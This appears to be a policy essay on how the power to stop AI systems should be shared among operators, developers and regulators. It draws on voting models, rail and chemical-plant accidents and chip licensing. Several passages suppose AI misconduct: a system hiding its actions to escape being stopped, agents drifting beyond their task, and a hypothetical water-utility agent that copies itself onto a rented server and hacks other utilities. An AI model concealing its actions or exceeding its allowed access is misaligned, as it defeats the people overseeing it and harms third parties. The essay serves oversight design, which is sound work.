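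No published study seems to have measured these correlations among the people who might stop an AI system, but there is good evidence about AI models, which developers already use as monitors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that were checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. From these votes, they estimated that the underlying judgements of openly available models from different families had an average correlation close to 0.6. Repeated runs of the same model made nearly identical mistakes. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, where each judge is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of judges would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single judge, depending on the correlation.

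Li and Hai also compared ways of choosing the number of votes. Basing it on how bad each kind of mistake would be, instead of using a simple majority, produced about four-fifths of the improvement they found. Allowing for correlated mistakes produced the rest, although it changed the chosen number in 41% of cases. Their tasks had known answers and no business depended on them, but the result suggests that lawmakers should first decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

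Their model also implies that a unanimous vote to stop can be weaker evidence of danger than a divided one. This can happen when holders are more likely to share a false alarm than a correct one, because a unanimous vote may then mean that they have all seen the same faulty alert.

Requiring more votes can also make things worse if the evidence is misleading. An AI system that hides what it is doing might reduce each holder's chance of voting to stop it from 70% to 20%. A single holder would then fail to stop it 80% of the time, and a majority vote of five would fail 94% of the time. Under the one-vote rule, the five would fail only 33% of the time.

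### Holders with opposite leans

Having some holders who are readier to stop systems and others who are more reluctant does much less damage than shared mistakes. Suppose two of the five holders vote to stop 90% of dangerous systems and 9% of harmless ones, while two others vote to stop 50% and 1%. The fifth votes as before, so the averages are unchanged. Under the two-vote rule, this group does slightly better than five people with identical leans, with missed stops falling from 3.1% to about 1.8% and false stops from 2.3% to 2.0%.

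This works only if the holders still respond to the evidence. Suppose two of the five would always vote to stop a system and two never would. If stopping takes two votes, every system will be stopped. If it takes three, the fifth person decides, and if it takes four, no system will be stopped.

The number of votes required therefore also determines which side can win without persuading anyone else. Sah and Stiglitz mention one possible solution, a committee of smaller committees that must each approve. They suspect such complicated structures are rare because one that suits present conditions may do badly when conditions change.

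### Waiting for signatures

A correct vote doesn't help if it arrives after the damage is done. If one vote in five comes too late, the chance that a holder votes in time to stop a dangerous system falls from 70% to 56%. Under the two-vote rule, the chance that the system isn't stopped in time then rises from 3.1% to 12.1%.

People can stop a system sooner if they vote at the same time rather than in turn. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee causes the least delay because its members evaluate a project simultaneously, whereas each level of a hierarchy waits for the one below. If two officials in turn each took the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm, an AI agent could keep acting for an hour. A committee requires every member to examine every case, but for an urgent alarm, the faster decision is probably worth waking five people instead of two.

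### Stolen and coerced votes

A stolen password or a threat could give an attacker control of one vote. Under a one-vote rule, the attacker could then stop any system at will. Under a two-vote rule, the attacker also needs one of the four honest holders to make a mistake, which happens in 18.5% of attempts. But the attacker can keep trying, and after ten separate attempts the chance of at least one false stop would be about 87%, compared with about 13% under a three-vote rule.

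An attacker with one stolen vote might also withhold it to keep a dangerous system running. Under the three-vote rule, missed stops would rise from 16.3% to 34.8%, and under a rule that all five must agree, the system would never be stopped. If k of n people must agree, an attacker needs k votes to force a stop and n − k + 1 to block one. Under a two-of-five rule, an attacker needs two votes to force a stop and four to block one, while under a three-of-five rule, either takes three.

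Nuclear planners similarly worry that an enemy could paralyse a group by eliminating someone whose consent it needs. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, reports that Russia is thought to require two of three officials to authorise a launch. If none of the three has a veto, Russia could lose any one of them and still launch.

All these calculations assume that the attacker has to steal each vote separately. If the five holders log in through the same company's system, one break-in could capture all five votes, and the number of votes required would make no difference.

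## What arrangements could balance the opposing leans?

People close to an AI system should probably be able to make small, reversible stops without asking anyone. A broad stop should require approval from a higher authority, expire unless renewed, and be reviewed quickly by outsiders. Each of these rules reduces one kind of mistake and makes another more likely, so no rule suits every stop. Older industries have tried several of them, and some of their worst accidents happened because someone stopped a machine the wrong way.

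### Narrow stops for people on the spot, broad ones from above

The passenger alarm on a modern British train sensibly divides the power to stop the train between passengers and the driver. Pulling it at a platform applies the brakes. Anywhere else, Perez explains, it only alerts the driver, who may stop at once or wait until the train reaches a station, where people can get off safely. Passengers know about smoke in their carriage, but only the driver and the controllers know about hazards such as a tunnel or a train behind.

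The AI equivalent would let an employee stop one task and the operator's security staff stop an agent, while only a more senior body could withdraw a model from everyone. Some of the software already exists. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

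This arrangement mainly reduces missed stops, because whoever sees the danger doesn't have to wait for permission. It will produce more false stops, but each should do little harm because it interrupts one task instead of a whole service. In the voting example, letting any one of five people stop a system was the best rule only if a missed stop was at least 710 times as bad as a false one. Stopping only one task raises that ratio, provided it still ends the danger.

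People may not use the power, though. Any of the riders who passed a man trapped in an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes could have stopped it. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, Perez reports, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign worked, especially as the death had been in the news, but reminding people takes little effort.

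An alarm also has to produce a visible response. In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no reaction and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An operator who reports a dangerous model and hears nothing back may also try something drastic.

Misuse seems tolerable by comparison. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

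The most serious risk is that a small stop has large consequences. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters responded correctly to the danger they could see by shutting off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. But that left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

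Chemical plants reduce this risk by designing the shutdown in advance. Qualified operators follow written steps, and automatic systems bring the process to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a limit. Perez wants a similar safe stop for physical equipment that an AI agent controls. Anyone present could start it with a clearly marked manual control, without a password. His example is a connected oven that overheats while the only person at home is a child with no account. The control has to start the right shutdown sequence, which isn't always cutting the power.

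People on the spot may also see too little of what an agent is doing. An agent can move beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a stop by itself. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, an automated monitor caught 94.7% of such violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. Whoever watches the whole sequence therefore also needs the power to stop the agent.

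### Stops under written conditions that lapse

Pre-delegation suits stops that can't wait for permission, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious activity is already close to it. As a further safeguard, each stop could lapse unless the higher authority confirms it.

Feaver and Geers considered whether pre-delegation would suit cyber conflict. The case for giving authority to the specialists is that attacks are fast and often use methods nobody has seen before, and that political leaders may not understand the technical choices well enough to direct a response. But defenders often don't know who is attacking, and the attacks do limited damage, which makes the risk of delegating harder to justify.

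They therefore favour defensive acts, especially ones that affect only domestic networks. In 2008 malicious code from a flash drive reached US Central Command's computers. The Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide, although it never identified the attacker for certain. Officials had to be more careful on other people's machines. Before removing the Coreflood malware from infected computers in 2011, they had to notify the users and get their authorisation.

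An operator that stops its own agent is acting defensively in this sense, and so is a developer that suspends an account that is attacking others. A company that breaks into someone else's data centre to shut down an agent is not acting defensively, even if it has identified the right server. The server may also be doing work that people depend on, and Feaver and Geers warn that some attacks come from servers connected with public health and safety. Advance permission should therefore probably cover only systems that the holder already controls.

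The conditions are hard to write. The two authors expect cyber instructions to be more flexible than nuclear ones because attacks so often come as a surprise. They also warn that changes in technology may soon make today's rules obsolete. Flexible instructions would cover more unfamiliar dangers but also permit more false stops.

Someone must also recognise that a condition has been met. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure inside a building. The staff blamed a familiar problem, condensate collecting in the pipes, and believed the liquid was mostly water. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

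The person who holds the power to stop a system may also be dishonest. Feaver and Geers warn that a pre-delegated commander could make an illegitimate launch order look genuine, and the same could happen with a stop order. If a data-centre technician receives a correctly signed order to cut off a customer, the signature proves who sent it but not that the emergency is real. A second person could check the evidence first, but this gives up some of the speed that justified pre-delegation. For a narrow stop, it may be better for the technician to obey immediately while notifying the customer and a reviewer.

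Letting stops lapse limits the damage from a forged or mistaken order, but a correct stop can also lapse while it is still needed, because the system restarts if no further order arrives. London's Metropolitan Railway chose the opposite default in 1898. If a train broke down, the guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile and laid small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger.

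The railway's default suits a stop that does little harm and prevents something deadly, while an automatic time limit suits a broad stop that hurts more people the longer it lasts. Even then, a dangerous system should not restart just because an official missed a call. When the time runs out, the decision could instead pass to another named official, who must either restart the system or extend the stop and give reasons.

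The length of the period matters too. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order for up to sixty days if going to court first is impracticable. A hospital would find it very hard to go that long without its scheduling software.

### Different people to stop and to restart

Whoever stops a system may be a poor judge of when to restart it. An official who stopped it by mistake may not want to admit that, and one who was right to stop it may fear the blame if it goes wrong again. An official who can both stop and restart a system can also bargain over the restart. If someone else had held the power to end the stop on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had less to offer in exchange for the company's security commitments.

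Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning grounded aircraft to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two fatal crashes and before anyone had formally established the cause. China had grounded it two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective action each aircraft needed before flying again.

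This was only a partial separation, because the FAA controlled both the grounding and the return to service. But Boeing and the airlines couldn't declare the problem fixed themselves. For AI, Perez proposes that every emergency order state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that they have been met.

The choice of who approves a restart largely determines which mistake is more likely. An operator losing money would tend to restart too early and repeat the original danger, while a safety regulator might let a false stop last too long. An independent certifier with a deadline seems a reasonable compromise, although it may be hard to find one who understands the system and has no stake in it.

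Separation also fails if the first official can stop the system again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court ruled that this was not contempt, since the injunction had covered only the first order. For AI, the certifier could have to agree to any second stop based on the same evidence.

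Slow restarts could discourage people from stopping a system at all. A night engineer who knows that a mistaken stop will last a week may wait for more evidence. She should probably be able to restart the system herself after a narrow stop.

### Separate stops for the developer, the operator and the state

Developers, operators and the state could each have the power to stop an AI system without the others' consent. The developer could suspend an account or withdraw a model, the operator could end its own use, and the state could order the companies that run the servers to stop the system.

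Perez would write this into law by requiring whoever controls each site to maintain a working stop, use it when ordered, and agree on a joint plan with the others before the system goes into service. An agency would get emergency power over computing providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools, so that it could reach the servers. It could use that power only to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, and give reasons. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

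Letting the operator, the developer and the state each stop a system separately mainly reduces missed stops, since no single reluctant actor can keep the system running. Suppose each stops a dangerous system 70% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, as in the voting example. If they judge independently, all three miss a dangerous system only 2.7% of the time, but at least one stops a harmless system 14.3% of the time. They might be more independent than five colleagues in one office, because the operator sees local harm and the developer sees activity across many accounts. The state adds much less if it relies on the developer's logs.

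Stops at different sites can also interfere with each other. If an operator is using a model to shut down a chemical plant safely and the developer cuts off the model halfway through, the cutoff could cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The joint plan therefore has to specify who acts first and how they confirm that the system has stopped.

More ways to stop a system also give impostors and attackers more opportunities. Perez reports that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

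Stopping an AI system cannot undo a completed trade or recover a deleted file that nobody copied. Perez suggests a delay before certain actions become final. During the delay, a bank could hold a transfer or a company could keep deleted data recoverable. This would help the state most, because it will usually be the slowest of the three to act. He would make an exception where the delay itself is dangerous.

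He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. This requirement might change operators' behaviour more than any new rule about authority, because a hospital that can manage without an AI system has less reason to resist a stop.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

The state could also stop AI systems through a lock in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. A security module in each chip would require a new key at regular intervals. In related proposals, the manufacturer or a regulator would supply the key. The lock would work much like the code lock on a nuclear weapon.

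Under most existing rules, a company judges for itself whether a danger is serious enough to stop its system. With licensed chips, it would have to persuade someone else to let it continue. Perez considers licensing only a partial answer, because the result depends on who renews the licence and what evidence they have.

If the regulator can only refuse the next renewal, a chip will keep running for half the licence period on average. A 30-day licence would leave a dangerous system running for about 15 days. Mark Nitzberg's version, which renews permission every minute, would reduce the wait to about 30 seconds, but a brief failure in the supply of keys could then stop every chip that depended on it.

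A chip may also be doing several jobs at once, so refusing its licence could stop a hospital's software along with the dangerous agent. According to Axios, the think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip carried the lock. Otherwise a developer could move its work to unlocked chips.

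Licensed chips therefore look more useful for slow decisions than for emergencies. For example, a regulator might refuse to renew the licences of a company that had defied an earlier order, but it would need another way to stop an agent that was already breaking into a power company's computers.

### Quick review and protection for honest mistakes

Someone who stops a valuable system faces angry managers and customers immediately, while no one may ever see the harm she prevented. If she could also lose her job for being wrong, she will probably wait too long. Legal protection reduces this fear, and a quick outside review can end a mistaken stop before it does much damage.

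American law more clearly protects people who refuse work or report a danger than people who shut something down. Employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but federal rules reserve the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant for qualified operators. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who took the model offline before reporting the danger might not get the same protection.

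London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a prankster may have to pay a fine but a passenger who makes an honest mistake should not. The same test could protect an engineer who stops an AI system on evidence that turns out to be wrong. It should not protect someone who invented the evidence or ignored an obvious way to check it.

A fair reviewer would judge a decision about stopping an AI system by what the person who made it knew at the time and how long it would have taken to learn more, not by the outcome. A successful stop may look unnecessary because it can leave no damage, while a missed stop leaves investigators a wreck or a stolen database to examine.

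A reviewer who relies on the developer's account may also defer to it too easily. Perez would give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models, challenge findings and get answers from the regulator. If an operator provided credible evidence, the authorities would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Dario Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily.

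The faster a review has to be, the harder it is to do well. If the reviewer has only two days, the side with its documents ready will have an advantage, and that will often be the developer. The reviewer could first decide only whether the stop should continue, and decide who was at fault later, when there is time to study the evidence.

### One incident under three designs

Imagine a water company that runs its pumps with an AI agent built on a rented model. The company has told the agent to reduce its electricity bill. At 02:00 the agent starts a copy of itself on a rented cloud server, and the copy tries to break into other utilities' systems to read their supply contracts. It gets into the first at 02:10 and another every ten minutes after that. The agent and its copy both depend on the water company's account with the model's developer.

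An alarm reaches the water company's night engineer at 02:04, and she understands it at 02:06. The developer's monitor raises an alarm at 02:08. The duty officer at the national agency needs 40 minutes to get and check the evidence. Stopping the pumps abruptly could burst a water main.

In the assertive design, only the agency may order a stop, while in the delegative design, anyone able to stop a system may do so. In the mixed design, the engineer may make a narrow stop, and the developer may suspend an account if it has both its own alarm and a report from the operator. That suspension lapses after four hours unless the agency confirms it, and only an independent certifier can approve an earlier restart.

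| Time | Assertive | Delegative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:06 | The engineer calls the agency | The engineer cuts power to the agent's server; the pumps stop abruptly and a main bursts | The engineer alerts the developer and the agency, then starts moving the pumps to manual control |
| 02:10 | The duty officer begins checking; the copy enters the first utility | The copy enters the first utility | The copy enters the first utility |
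| 02:11 | The officer is still checking | The developer's night staff can't tell which accounts are involved | The pumps are on manual control, and the engineer disconnects the agent |
| 02:12 | The officer is still checking | The developer withdraws the model from every customer, which stops the copy | The developer suspends the water company's account, which stops the copy |
| 02:50 | The officer orders a stop; the copy enters the fifth utility | After complaints from hospitals, a manager restores the model and the copy resumes | The agency confirms the suspension and orders the cloud company to shut down the rented server |
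| 02:58 | The pumps are on manual control, and the developer suspends the account | The copy is still running | The cloud company confirms that the server is off |
| 03:00 | The attack is over, with five utilities affected | The copy enters a second utility | The attack is over, with one utility affected |

The mixed design does best here partly because these assumptions favor it. If the engineer had mistaken the alarm for a familiar fault, as the staff at La Porte did, the developer would have had only one of the two signals it needed and would have had to wait for the agency. In the delegative design, the developer could still have acted at 02:12.

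The copy might also have carried its own downloaded model, in which case it would not have needed the developer and suspending the account would have achieved nothing. In both the assertive and the mixed designs, the attack would then have continued until the agency reached the cloud company, and would have affected about five utilities by then. In the delegative design, it would have continued until someone at the cloud company noticed.

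Now suppose the alarm was false. The water company had hired the agent's operators to test the other utilities' defences, with those utilities' consent, and nobody had told the night engineer. Under the assertive design, the duty officer would discover this within 40 minutes and nothing would stop. Under the delegative design, the town would have a burst main and every customer of the developer would lose the model for more than half an hour. Under the mixed design, the engineer would interrupt the test and run the pumps by hand until the certifier reached whoever had arranged the test.
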